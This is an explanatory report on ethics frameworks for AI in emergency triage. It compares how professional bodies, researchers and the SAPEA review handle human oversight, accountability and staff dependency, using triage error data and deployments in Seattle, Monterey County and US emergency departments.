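# Ethics frameworks for AI in emergency triage: human oversight, accountability and dependency

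## Emergency triage, the AI used in it, and the three principles

Triage means sorting patients or callers by urgency when a service cannot help them all at once. Call-takers do it by telephone, paramedics do it at accidents and disasters, and nurses do it at the entrance of emergency departments, usually within minutes and with little information. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now monitor emergency calls and prompt the call-taker, others suggest to a nurse how urgent a patient is, and a few deal with callers on their own.

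Professional bodies, science academies, research projects and lawmakers have responded by publishing frameworks, which are sets of principles or requirements for how AI should be built, used or supervised. For example, US emergency medicine organizations have issued a joint statement, and the EU's AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. Much of this writing focuses on human oversight (whether a person can catch the AI's mistakes), accountability (who is responsible for them) and dependency (what happens to staff and services that come to rely on the AI). Judging whether such principles protect patients requires some knowledge of how triage works and how often people get it wrong without AI.

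### One patient's path

A 63-year-old man has a sudden pain between his shoulder blades. The wall of his aorta, the main artery from the heart, has begun to tear. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) gives estimated mortality for tears close to the heart as 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms start. Fewer than half of the 480 patients with this condition in the study's records complained of chest pain on arrival. This man doesn't present like a textbook case either, and nobody he meets in the next hour knows what he has.

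His wife calls the emergency number. The call-taker follows a protocol, a script of questions tied to symptoms, and the answers determine what help is sent and how fast. *DispatchMAS* (2025), a paper on AI agents for emergency dispatch, points out that vague descriptions, language barriers and the caller's distress all make this harder. Even with scripts and training, call-takers have trouble recognizing some time-critical conditions, including cardiac arrest.

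The ambulance crew can take the patient's pulse and blood pressure and record an electrocardiogram, which a telephone call-taker cannot do. For some heart attacks, the crew's diagnosis lets the hospital's cardiac team start work before the patient arrives. This is rarely possible with a torn aorta, and only about a third of the aortic patients studied by Sax and colleagues came by ambulance.

At the front desk he meets the triage nurse. *Emergency Department Triage* (American College of Emergency Physicians and Emergency Nurses Association, 2025) describes triage as a rapid evaluation that establishes the order or place in which staff should see patients. The work takes skill, and the nurses' association wants anyone who does it to have at least a year of emergency experience and to have taken a triage course (Proehl, *Triage Qualifications and Competency*, 2025).

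In the United States this nurse almost certainly uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. The nurse asks four questions in order:

- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1. The man is awake and talking, so the nurse moves on.
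- Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is he in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2. This is where he belongs, but he plays the pain down and mentions that he moved furniture yesterday. The nurse suspects a strained muscle.
- How many kinds of resources will his care use? Blood tests count as one however many there are, and an X-ray is another. Two or more kinds make level 3, one makes level 4, none makes level 5. He gets a 3.
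- Do the vital signs call for a second look? For an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or oxygen saturation below 92% would be a reason to reconsider. His are normal.

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set how long a patient can wait for care at each triage level. The ESI does not, so the patient's wait depends on how full the department is. Crowding can also distort the rating. The handbook describes colleagues pressing nurses to downgrade patients because beds or staff are short, and calls the practice dangerous.

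The man is a case of under-triage, a rating less urgent than the patient's condition. Over-triage is the reverse, and it also harms patients, because everyone rated too high joins the queue ahead of someone else. Sax and colleagues found that 30% of patients with a torn aorta were rated 3, as he was. The patients they classed as under-triaged waited about 18 minutes longer for an order of the drug that eases strain on the artery, and 64 minutes longer to leave for definitive care.

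### How often human triage errs

The best-known large-sample figure comes from an earlier study by the same group, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Kaiser Permanente's northern California health system between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses defined the care that would justify each triage level, and a program then compared nurses' ratings with the care patients later received. By this measure, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, with 28.9% over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged.

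The 3.3% looks reassuring mostly because critical illness is rare. Of the patients who turned out to need critical interventions, nurses had put 65.9% in level 1 or 2 and about a third in lower-priority levels. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients after adjustment for other factors. Children fare worse than adults overall. In a study of more than a million pediatric visits in the same region, reported by MDedge, nurses rated only 34.1% correctly and under-triaged 7.4%.

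The California study judged triage ratings in hindsight, so a nurse who rated a patient sensibly on what anyone could have known at the desk may still count as wrong. It also covered only one health system and used a version of the scale that has since been replaced. The result also depends heavily on which patients are counted as critical. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital and counted as critical only patients who died in the hospital or reached intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses had rated 12.4% of those patients at level 3 or lower, far fewer than the third in California.

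The narrower outcome probably explains part of the gap. Another part may be that the Boston nurses put 39% of all visits in the top two levels, compared with 18% in California. A department that calls more patients urgent will miss fewer of the sick ones, but it will also put less sick patients at the front of the queue with them. There is no single human error rate for an AI system to beat, so a claim that one outperforms nurses means little unless the reader knows which errors the comparison counted.

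The harm caused by wrong ratings is also hard to judge. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, found that under-triaged high-acuity patients waited on average 8 minutes longer for care than correctly rated ones, while over-triaged low-acuity patients stayed 42 minutes longer than correctly rated ones. These averages don't show cases like the torn aorta, or cases in which a wrong rating made no difference. In the 2025 study, under-triaged heart attack patients got their heart tracing as quickly as the others, without anyone correcting their rating, because nurses in these departments followed a rapid-tracing protocol whatever level they assigned.

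### Four uses of AI

**Classifying emergency calls.** In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti listens to every medical call to 911, the US emergency number. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that when the software detects a call that might suit a nurse-staffed telephone line, it shows a message on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher has to decide whether to act on it while still talking to the caller. Only the dispatcher sees the message, and the Fire Department had never told the public that AI was involved. Fire officials say that the dispatcher keeps the final authority and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

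The live prompts began in December 2023, and the department says they increased calls sent to the nurse line by 32%. Its medical director had hoped that dispatchers would also use the line more consistently, but they did not. The department has no figures on whether callers are better off.

**Suggesting an acuity level to a triage nurse.** *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in three US emergency departments. It takes the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems, and estimates the probabilities of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. If either of the first two probabilities passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level and a plain-language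 explanation within seconds, and may assign a different level.

The nurse then has perhaps a minute or two to weigh it, often with interruptions. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and found interruptions in 57% of them. A program has an advantage here because interruptions don't stop it from taking a patient's history into account. In the 2023 Kaiser study, for example, patients on insulin or a related class of diabetes drugs were 30% more likely to be under-triaged, and a busy nurse can easily overlook a prescription. But the program depends on what the nurse records. If the nurse enters "back pain after lifting" for the man with the torn aorta, the program starts from the same misleading story.

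When AI advises patients directly, the patient or caller may be the only person who sees or hears its output. People consult chatbots and symptom checkers before they call anyone, and they are badly placed to judge how much time their condition allows. Some emergency centers also let AI handle calls. In Monterey County, California, an AI system took 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, according to the county's 911 director in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a collection of case studies from the US telecommunications agency. The system had classified those 2,920 as non-emergency or general information queries, but the director didn't report how many, if any, it had misjudged. In New Orleans, AI triages calls when every call-taker is busy, particularly calls from around a known incident.

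**Sorting casualties in disasters.** Rescuers at a mass-casualty scene give each person a color, typically red for immediate treatment, yellow for urgent and green for minor injuries. *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics* reports a trial with dummies in which sorting took a little over half a minute per patient. The researchers calculated an average of about 25 seconds for a realistic mix of injuries. No AI took part, but an AI's suggestion would have to fit into a similarly short time. It could go to the medic with the casualty or to a commander allocating ambulances.

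Evidence from real disasters is thin. Da’Costa, Teke and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-driven triage in emergency departments* that AI has improved resource distribution during mass-casualty events, but they name no event and give no numbers in that passage.

### Oversight, accountability and dependency

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each recommendation before it takes effect, as the Seattle dispatcher and the triage nurse do. With a human *on the loop*, the AI acts within set limits while a person, such as a supervisor watching automated calls, monitors it and can step in. With the human *out of the loop*, the AI acts and nobody can intervene in time.

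These labels fit best when the AI produces something to approve. Seattle's software prompts the dispatcher only when it detects a candidate for the nurse line, and without a prompt the dispatcher has nothing to accept or reject. This is harmless as long as dispatchers judge every call themselves, but it becomes hazardous if they start waiting for the prompt.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, answer for it and, where the law requires, pay for the harm. These duties can fall to different people. If a software prompt in Seattle led a dispatcher to misroute a caller, Corti might be the only party able to explain the prompt, the dispatcher would have made the decision, and a court might make the city or its ambulance contractor pay. Corti says trained dispatchers make every determination. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a person wrongly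 routed away from 911 "has a right to know how it happened", but a caller who doesn't know that AI was listening would not think to ask about it.

Dependency covers three problems with different remedies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, as when a nurse sees a gray, sweating patient but enters level 4 because the system suggested it. Deskilling is losing a skill, or failing to develop it, because a machine does the task. A nurse who has rated patients only with a suggestion on the screen may never learn to rate them without one. Operational dependency is a service's inability to work safely when a system or its supplier fails. It can affect even a department with skilled, skeptical nurses if nobody has kept a paper procedure.

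Dependency also weakens human oversight. A human reviewer makes triage safer only if they judge each case independently and are right often enough when they disagree with the AI. Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to accept the AI's suggestion without judging the case themselves, and deskilling makes their own judgment less reliable. Even without these problems, the error rates above mean that some overrides will replace a correct suggestion with a wrong one.

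### Testing a principle against an incident

An operational incident is an event in a working service in which a system's error, misuse or failure harmed people or could have harmed them. Testing a principle against an incident involves comparing what the principle required with what people did, then judging whether compliance would have interrupted the chain of events. The test has three possible results.

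An incident may occur where a principle was not followed. For example, a framework may say that dispatchers must be free to reject prompts, while a service rewards them for agreeing with the software. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates raised this worry about Seattle, although the Fire Department says it does not penalize disagreement. An incident in such a service would be evidence about enforcement, but little evidence about whether the principle works.

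TechTarget reported that UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system, had assured its nurses they could override a triage tool called KATE without getting into trouble. In the first weeks, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how sick a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. The nurse concluded that KATE had detected something. Oversight worked as designed, but the nurse's judgment seems to have been worse than the tool's. The anecdote was told to explain how staff came to trust the tool, and it doesn't establish that the override harmed the patient. But it suggests a risk, since a nurse who has had this experience may hesitate to override the tool when it is wrong.

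In 2022, before Seattle's AI prompts existed, Pamela Hogan called 911, was transferred to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, a delay that the ambulance company's contract allowed. She never received care and was later found dead at home. Her estate is suing. If an AI prompt had suggested the transfer, a human oversight rule requiring a dispatcher to approve every transfer would have been met without shortening her wait.

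One incident can give different results for different principles, and it is easy to read too much into a failure because incident reports record mostly failures. When a nurse notices a bad suggestion and enters the correct triage level, the patient gets treated and usually nobody files a report. A principle that works nine times out of ten could therefore appear in the records only when it fails. Estimating how often oversight succeeds requires experiments and studies of systems in daily use that count the errors caught as well as those missed.

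## What emergency medicine and nursing bodies ask for

To judge an incident against a principle, we need to know what the principle required and who had to do it. The professional bodies in emergency care are often vague about both. Physicians' and nurses' organizations each put their own profession in charge of the AI, although the person at the triage desk is usually a nurse. The most detailed instructions appear in a journal article, and most organizations' own policies are much shorter.

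### The US joint statement and its revision

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), which has more than 38,000 members, set up a task force on AI in 2024. According to UW–Madison's *UW physician helps shape national guidance on AI in emergency medicine*, the task force published three reports in 2025 and then became a permanent committee. ACEP also hosted a two-day summit on AI in October 2025. ACEP's *Emergency Physicians* (2025), a news item from that week, lists eight other physicians' organizations whose members took part, including those for academic emergency physicians, department chairs, residency directors and trainees, and the boards that certify specialists.

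On March 18, 2026, ACEP's *Leading EM Organizations Issue Consensus Statement on Artificial Intelligence in EM* (2026) announced that the participants had approved a joint statement. That text, ACEP's *Statement of Principles*, has ten short points. Under its principles, emergency physicians "retain authority for patient care decisions", which the organizations describe as human in the loop. Physicians also lead the governance of AI and have the main say in selecting, designing, validating and using it. Other points call for training before deployment, independent validation and monitoring of how tools perform in real use.

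ACEP had planned a second meeting for May, and its revised *Statement of Principles* (2026) followed in July. The revision keeps the same ten points, five of them word for word, but changes "should" to "must" in two places. AI must now enhance clinical judgment and not replace it, and scholars must disclose their use of AI. The second change is unrelated to triage. The first is less strict than it sounds, because the subject of the sentence is AI. If nurses accept every suggestion without checking it, the sentence doesn't specify whether they, their managers or the vendor breached the principle.

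A less conspicuous edit, which may matter more, changed where physicians were to have the main say over AI tools, from "in the emergency department" in March to "in emergency care" in July. Read literally, the new wording covers AI tools in ambulances and call centers, including software like Seattle's, which monitors 911 calls. Unlike the March text, the July text also links the use of patients' data to informed consent and disclosure.

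The largest change concerns trainees. In March the organizations encouraged educators to have trainees demonstrate clinical reasoning and skills before bringing AI into their practice. The July wording keeps the word "first" but adds "progressive, supervised integration" of the tools as competence develops. This is more realistic, because the March rule was probably impossible to follow in a department where the software shows its suggestion to whoever logs in. It is also arguably better teaching, since these trainees will have to catch AI errors for the rest of their careers. But the July rule doesn't set a level of competence at which a trainee may start, and the organizations still only "encourage" it. It also applies to trainees in emergency medicine, who are physicians, while the person learning to triage with a suggestion on the screen is usually a nurse.

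Accountability is one of the points that did not change. The organizations endorse "shared accountability among clinicians, vendors, and institutions" for outcomes that AI influences. Each of the three parties can still blame the other two, although naming vendors makes it harder for them to say that the clinician decides everything. There is a reason not to fix each party's share of the blame in advance, since the right division probably differs from case to case. But when the nurse at UMass Memorial overrode KATE about 20 minutes before a patient's seizure, this principle would have made the nurse, the hospital and KATE's maker all accountable without specifying who should explain the decision to the patient or who should investigate it. Courts and contracts should settle who pays, but a professional statement could have assigned those two tasks.

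Neither version mentions over-reliance on AI, incident reporting, or what staff should do when a system fails. The nearest phrase is "real-world performance monitoring", which a hospital could satisfy by collecting near-miss reports or by checking an accuracy figure once a month.

Some of this vagueness comes from having to get nine organizations to agree on ten points. ACEP's task force went into far more detail in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (Dash, Macalalad and colleagues, 2026), which the College's board endorsed in 2025 and a journal published in September 2026. The paper proposes a three-stage vetting process in which a tool that fails one stage goes no further until its makers have fixed the problem.

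The first step is to check whether the tool solves a real problem in the department, whether anyone on the company's team has worked in an emergency department, and whether peer hospitals already pay for it. Next, clinicians identify the exact step at which a recommendation would appear and judge whether staff could act on it, given staffing levels, queues and the number of alerts they already get. They also review costs and ethical problems. The last stage covers deployment and monitoring. High-risk tools may begin with a silent deployment, in which the software runs on live patient records but hides its output, so that the department can see how it performs before any clinician relies on it.

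A silent deployment tests the software well, but it can't show how a nurse will respond to a suggestion, so a tool could pass and still produce a lot of automation bias. Dash and colleagues want clinicians to track how a tool influences decisions after launch, which might detect this bias, though they don't name it. They also propose a national advisory council that would make nonbinding recommendations, partly because they expect regulators, insurers or large technology firms to impose requirements that overlook what happens at the bedside if emergency physicians don't agree on guidance.

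### Who has the last word at the triage desk

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the specialty's professional body in the UK, gives the final decision to "the Emergency Clinician", a term that could include nurses. RCEM's *Position Statement regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2022) requires that this clinician be able to override an algorithm's output, and that AI findings therefore be "explainable". The statement is four years old but remains the College's main text on clinical AI. Its 2025 statement covers only trainees' use of AI in their reflective logs.

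The need to override AI ratings is a weaker argument for requiring explanations than it appears. A nurse can reject a suggested level 4 for a gray, sweating man without an explanation. Explanations help more in unclear cases, where the nurse has to work out whether the rating reflects a real finding or a misread entry. Even then, the nurse has little time, and a fluent justification for a wrong rating might make it harder to reject. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations improve decisions to override, and RCEM cites none on this point.

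RCEM also wants standard operating procedures for acting on AI findings, including discrepancies. These may do more for patients than the right to override, because they force a department to decide in advance what happens when a nurse and the software disagree. Developers should have evaluated the tool in a UK emergency department or in a way that reflects how one works, and outsiders should be able to scrutinize the populations used to test it. RCEM asks for a commitment to surveillance, reporting and updates after launch, but doesn't specify who reports to whom. It says only that "consideration should be given to" all these matters, so a department could follow the guidance without adopting any of the recommendations.

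The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA) is the only one of these bodies to address AI in triage specifically. In its 2025 position, which Proehl wrote, the ENA allows validated AI programs to support triage but holds that they cannot replace the "real-time involvement of a competent triage clinician". The "real-time" requirement would seem to rule out a department where a kiosk rates arriving patients and a nurse reviews the list every 15 minutes. A hospital could meet many oversight principles by having someone sign off afterwards, but probably not this one.

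The evidence in the ENA's background section doesn't clearly favor nurses. Proehl cites one study in which a machine learning program assigned triage levels significantly more accurately than nurses did. A systematic review found that such models predicted death, critical care and hospitalization better than conventional triage scales. However, a 2024 study comparing ChatGPT with people noted a tendency to over-triage and concluded that AI was not reliable enough to replace triage clinicians. If accuracy were the only consideration, "cannot replace" would be hard to defend as a claim about every program. Proehl's stronger point is that software and a nurse together draw on more data than either does alone. That is a reason to keep the nurse, provided the nurse contributes something the software lacks.

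The ENA's position and the US joint statement are hard to apply together at a triage desk. ACEP and its partners say that emergency physicians have authority over patient care decisions. If a triage level is such a decision, a physician had authority over the 3 that the nurse gave the man with the torn aorta, but no physician was there. Requiring a physician to approve every rating would add a wait to triage, which is supposed to manage the queue. If a triage level is not a patient care decision, the joint statement's human-in-the-loop principle doesn't cover triage at all. The most sensible reading is that nurses exercise the authority under rules that physicians have approved, but the statement doesn't mention nurses.

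Who governs triage software matters in practice because someone has to choose its settings, such as the threshold at which the tool that Levin and colleagues describe recommends level 1 or 2. Lowering that threshold reduces under-triage but increases over-triage. Under physician-led governance, physicians would have the main say over the threshold, while nurses would deal with the resulting queue and be the first to notice if the threshold was wrong.

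Emergency physicians and nurses can already settle such questions through joint policy. The American College of Emergency Physicians and the Emergency Nurses Association revised their joint policy on triage in January 2025, nine months before the AI summit, but they have addressed AI separately, as have general nursing bodies. The American Nurses Association convened a think tank on AI in nursing in 2026, and its *American Nurses Association Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* responds to physician-led governance by asking for nurses to lead. The Australian College of Nursing holds that nurses must always remain the decision maker. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* is milder and asks that AI support nursing judgment without replacing it.

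### A framework with named checkpoints

*An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues, July 2026) assigns tasks to both nurses and physicians. Nearly all of its eleven authors are from US emergency medicine departments. The framework covers tools that interact directly with patients, from symptom questionnaires before a visit to automated messages after it. It sets one firm limit: AI should not independently determine a patient's triage level, final diagnosis or definitive treatment, or discharge anyone who might be unstable.

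For the man with the torn aorta, a visit under this framework would go roughly as follows.

1. Before or on arrival, he describes his symptoms on a phone or tablet. Staff check any entry that could imply how urgent he is. The questionnaire must not delay triage, so optional questions wait until the nurse has done the basic safety checks.
2. At the desk, his answers may fill in parts of the Emergency Severity Index assessment. A licensed triage nurse assigns the level.
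3. While he waits, the system may show him an expected waiting time, labeled as an estimate. If he reports a dangerous change in his symptoms, a nurse must reassess him at once, and the software must not simply reassure him.
4. A language model may then take a fuller history. Nurses or quality coordinators review low-risk output, and physicians decide on high-risk recommendations and on those that conflict with other findings. Medical directors oversee periodic audits and changes to the model.
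5. If he goes home, a clinician reviews and signs off his discharge instructions. Each automated message afterwards has a designated staff member who must act on his reply within a set time.

The paper divides up the reviewing because emergency physicians "cannot reasonably review all generated content", a practical problem that the US joint statement does not address. It is strictest about discharge materials, partly because up to 18% of those written by earlier language models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies. Newer models do better, but the paper still calls for a clinician to check every discharge text.

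One part of the framework that would give a department trouble is the separation between recording the patient's story and rating its urgency, because the framework also allows the story to fill in parts of the triage assessment. If a patient types that his back hurts after moving furniture, the nurse starts from a form that already suggests a strained muscle. Checking entries that imply urgency would catch an exaggerated complaint more easily than one that misleadingly sounds harmless.

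The other is a conflict over who decides. The summary of the phases gives the triage nurse the final decision on the triage level. A later passage makes physicians the "endpoint of accountability" for high-risk recommendations, including those that affect triage level. Suppose the software flags the man's sudden pain as a possible aortic emergency and the nurse wants to enter a 3. The 3 stands under the first rule, but a physician has to decide under the second. The intended rule is probably that nurses decide routinely and physicians settle disputes. A department would have to put that in writing, along with how quickly the physician must answer. Rehman and colleagues tell hospitals to ask vendors about response times and what happens when nobody responds, but don't propose times themselves.

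They also tell hospitals to ask vendors when the system will stop and call a clinician. Their examples include unstable vital signs, an altered mental state, psychiatric crisis, pregnancy and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). The man with the torn aorta had none of these, so the software would have continued to triage him.

The framework goes much further on accountability than the joint statement. Rehman and colleagues see a risk that responsibility "diffuses across vendors, clinicians, and health systems", the same three parties among whom ACEP and its partners share it. They propose an accountability matrix, a table drawn up before launch that assigns each responsibility to a party, and a log of every high-risk recommendation and every override. They also want hospitals to ask how the contract divides liability and whether the vendor will preserve its logs and cooperate in a lawsuit.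 Patients would have a role through representatives of the communities most affected, who would see the performance data and have formal authority to have a tool paused or withdrawn. None of the professional bodies' texts proposes a similar role.

All this takes staff time, and the article concedes that a paper form or a nurse-led protocol may be safer or more practical in many places. It cites studies supporting many of the parts but reports no department that has run the whole arrangement, so the term "evidence-based" fits the parts better than the combination.

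The criteria, which include safety, equity and accountability, draw partly on the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. Dash and colleagues cite the same guidance, the closest thing these texts have to a common source. But RCEM relied on British evidence standards and on guidelines for reporting research, Proehl relied mostly on studies of triage and nursing, and the US joint statement has no references. The texts' similar statements on oversight are weak evidence that they share a tested foundation.

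### Keeping skills, and working without the system

The American College of Physicians (ACP) has thought hardest about deskilling, though it represents specialists in internal medicine and is separate from ACEP. On August 31, 2026, ACP (2026) announced an ethics paper on AI in medical practice, with competence as one of its three guideposts. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the paper argues that deskilling is an ethical problem as well as an educational one, because patients are harmed when an automated system errs and the physician can no longer catch the error.

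This ties dependency to oversight, while the emergency medicine texts mostly treat the two separately. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the paper's main concern is trainees and less experienced physicians, and it calls for physicians to recommit to their core competencies while building new ones for AI.

One objection is that clinicians keep a skill by using it, and if the software is more accurate, patients they rate without it for practice get worse care. The objection is weaker if staff practice on simulated patients, or enter their own rating before the suggestion appears. Even so, maintaining skills takes staff time or puts patients at risk, and a call to recommit to competence leaves open who should bear that burden.

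The ACP would also limit autonomous AI to rare, low-risk and simple decisions, and require that a clinician can always step in. That is sensible for many tasks but difficult to apply to triage, where nobody knows yet whether the case is low-risk. The limit offers little protection when the same software also decides which cases are low-risk, as Monterey County's system did for the calls it resolved alone.

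The ENA has a more concrete tool against deskilling, though it wasn't designed for AI. Proehl calls for ongoing checks of every triage clinician's competence through observation and record review, with further training where needed. In a department that uses AI, record review would measure the nurse and the software together, so a nurse who accepted every suggestion from a good system would look excellent. To assess the nurse's own skill, the reviewer would need cases that the nurse rated without seeing a suggestion. Proehl also notes that experienced nurses may trust their own reading of ambiguous signs too much, while less experienced nurses may follow protocols strictly. If less experienced nurses treat an AI suggestion like a protocol, they are the most likely to follow a bad one.

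Operational dependency gets less attention. In its 2024 policy on AI, the ACP held that physicians must remain able to make appropriate decisions independently in case AI support becomes unavailable, according to Medical Xpress (2024). That covers individual physicians, but a department also needs forms, enough staff for the slower manual process, and someone with the authority to switch over. Rehman and colleagues come closest to addressing these needs. They want every patient-facing tool paired with an equivalent service from staff. They also tell clinicians to ask hospital leaders who can disable the system at once (the "kill switch"), what would trigger that, and how staff would work in the meantime.

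Dash and colleagues add the risk that the supplier goes out of business. They advise hospitals to check that a company has enough money for a partnership of several years, since the youngest startups may have raised less than $500,000. They warn that the hospital could waste its investment, but they don't discuss what would happen to patients if the company failed after nurses had come to depend on its product.

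### Other regions, and how the texts compare

Emergency physicians' organizations in other regions have published less. The European Society for Emergency Medicine devotes a chapter of a report on staff shortages to AI. The chapter lists over-reliance and deskilling as threats, but it is mostly about saving work, and it calls for a consensus statement among emergency physicians on when to use AI. The International Federation for Emergency Medicine (IFEM) has written a white paper on AI. IFEM's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* describes an online event in March 2026 that had the white paper on its program. None of the six latest statements on the *Position Statements* page of the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians is about AI. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine doesn't seem to have issued a statement on AI either.

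The table below compares the texts that set out principles or procedures. A *specific duty* requires an identifiable person or organization to do something an outsider could check, though in a nonbinding text it is still only advice. A *general statement* endorses an aim without assigning such a duty. *Silence* means the text doesn't address the matter. Several entries are borderline.

| Text | Human oversight | Accountability | Dependency |
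|---|---|---|---|
| US joint statement, July 2026 (ACEP) | General statement: physicians retain authority, with no procedure for triage | General statement: clinicians, vendors and institutions share it | General statement on trainees' skills; silence on automation bias and outages |
| Task force consensus (Dash and colleagues) | Specific duty: clinicians vet tools in three stages and monitor them | General statement: a report documents each decision to adopt a tool | Specific duty to check the supplier's finances; silence on deskilling and automation bias |
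| UK statement, 2022 (RCEM) | Specific duty: clinicians can override, and departments have procedures for discrepancies | General statement: surveillance and reporting, with nobody named | Silence, unless the training it asks for on "bias based on AI output" includes automation bias |
| ENA position, 2025 (Proehl) | Specific duty: a competent triage clinician takes part in real time | Silence on who answers for errors involving AI | General statement: competence checks for all triage clinicians, not adapted to AI |
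| Patient-facing framework (Rehman and colleagues) | Specific duty: named roles review output at each phase | Specific duty: accountability matrix and logs of overrides | Specific duty to provide a staffed alternative; silence on deskilling and automation bias |
| ACP ethics paper, 2026 (epocrates; Psychiatric Times) | General statement: independent judgment, with autonomous AI rare and low-risk | General statement: AI itself cannot be accountable to patients | General statement: physicians must guard against deskilling |

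## Frameworks for emergency calls, disasters and mass casualties

The hospital texts are mostly written for a nurse assessing one patient at a desk. A call-taker can't see the patient, and a medic after a bombing may have dozens of them. Guidance for these settings comes from science academies, associations of emergency call centers and, for casualties seen from the air, researchers who work on military drones. It addresses failing networks and suppliers more than most guidance from medical bodies does, but it is often vague about who should step in.

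### The European academies' review

In 2025 the European Commission's emergency coordination center asked for a summary of the evidence on AI in crises. Eight independent experts wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) for SAPEA, a consortium of European science academies. They finished it in under six months, whereas a full review usually takes nine to twelve. Most of it concerns floods, wildfires, damage mapping and disinformation, and it mentions triage only briefly. But like the medical bodies, the experts had to consider how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

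SAPEA distinguishes between having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. With a human in the loop, approval is meaningful only if the person can understand and question the advice. With a human on the loop, the supervisor has to notice that something needs stopping. SAPEA counts a system as out of the loop if it runs without routine oversight, even if somebody can still switch it off. By that definition, Monterey County's AI was out of the loop if nobody was following the calls it resolved by itself. SAPEA reads the EU's AI Act as prohibiting out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses.

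SAPEA's review does not establish which configuration a dispatch center should choose. It writes that there "appears to be no evidence as yet" on adequate levels of control for different uses in crisis management, although researchers have studied the question for weapons, automated vehicles and health care. This gap complicates one of SAPEA's own policy options, which would require certification of AI tools for emergency response, with independent audits of fairness, explainability and robustness. An auditor could measure the software's robustness but would have to guess whether one supervisor is enough for twenty automated calls.

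SAPEA sets limits using the *moral operational design domain*, a concept from work on meaningful human control. An ordinary operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system can work. The moral version adds what the system ought to do, and people should use the system only where the two overlap. The review gives no examples from triage, but here are three. Software can probably rank casualties by how many years they have left to live, but many people would say it ought not to. It ought to recognize a torn aorta in a man who complains of a strained back, but often it can't. Flagging a dangerously low oxygen reading is something it both can and ought to do, so it falls in the overlap. A system's maker can document what the system can do but has no special standing to decide what it ought to do, and SAPEA doesn't specify who has that standing.

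The SAPEA review sets one moral boundary, that nobody should refer morally challenging decisions or trade-offs to an AI tool. Its reasons are that the values at stake are hard to formalize, software can't take part in democratic deliberation, and software's mandate to make such decisions is questionable. Applied literally, this rule would end AI triage, because assigning any triage level puts one person ahead of another. But SAPEA's examples are larger-scale decisions, such as those governments faced in the COVID-19 pandemic, and in its conclusions SAPEA softens the rule by calling the use of AI for moral decisions "contested".

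Elsewhere in its review, SAPEA offers a better way to apply the rule. It wants people to settle the rules for a decision before a crisis, including the thresholds for action and the principles of priority, and to keep those rules independent of whatever tool applies them. In triage, an ambulance service would decide how much over-triage it will accept to avoid one missed emergency, and the software would work to that figure. Somebody could then answer for the figure even if the software's prediction about a patient was wrong.

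The separation is less clear in practice. The tool that Levin and colleagues describe relies partly on predicted hospital admissions, which reflect doctors' decisions about earlier patients. A commander with two critical casualties and one ambulance may also face a choice that no rule settles.

SAPEA also admits, in a comparison of crisis tools with the AI Act's requirements, that human-in-the-loop arrangements are "not consistently implemented or tested under stress". A case study of the pandemic suggests why this matters. Overloaded UK health workers reported that they had to give up their skepticism about AI support. Staff shortages brought in clinicians with too little experience, and less experienced clinicians tend to agree with an AI's suggestions faster and more often. Systematic reviews also found a high risk of bias in the vast majority of AI models for reading COVID-19 chest scans.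 Human checking was probably weakest when it was most needed, and a drill under a normal workload would not have revealed the problem.

The review's main disaster example went better. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organization Rescue Global used software from a research project called ORCHID to filter unverified reports and draft plans. Responders refined the plans and then used the software to monitor for assumptions that no longer held, so it was partly checking their work. SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save "a number of lives" but gives no figure. Nick Jennings, a member of SAPEA's working group, had helped to develop the idea behind the deployment. The case also involved planning rather than triage, and the responders had to adapt how they worked to the software.

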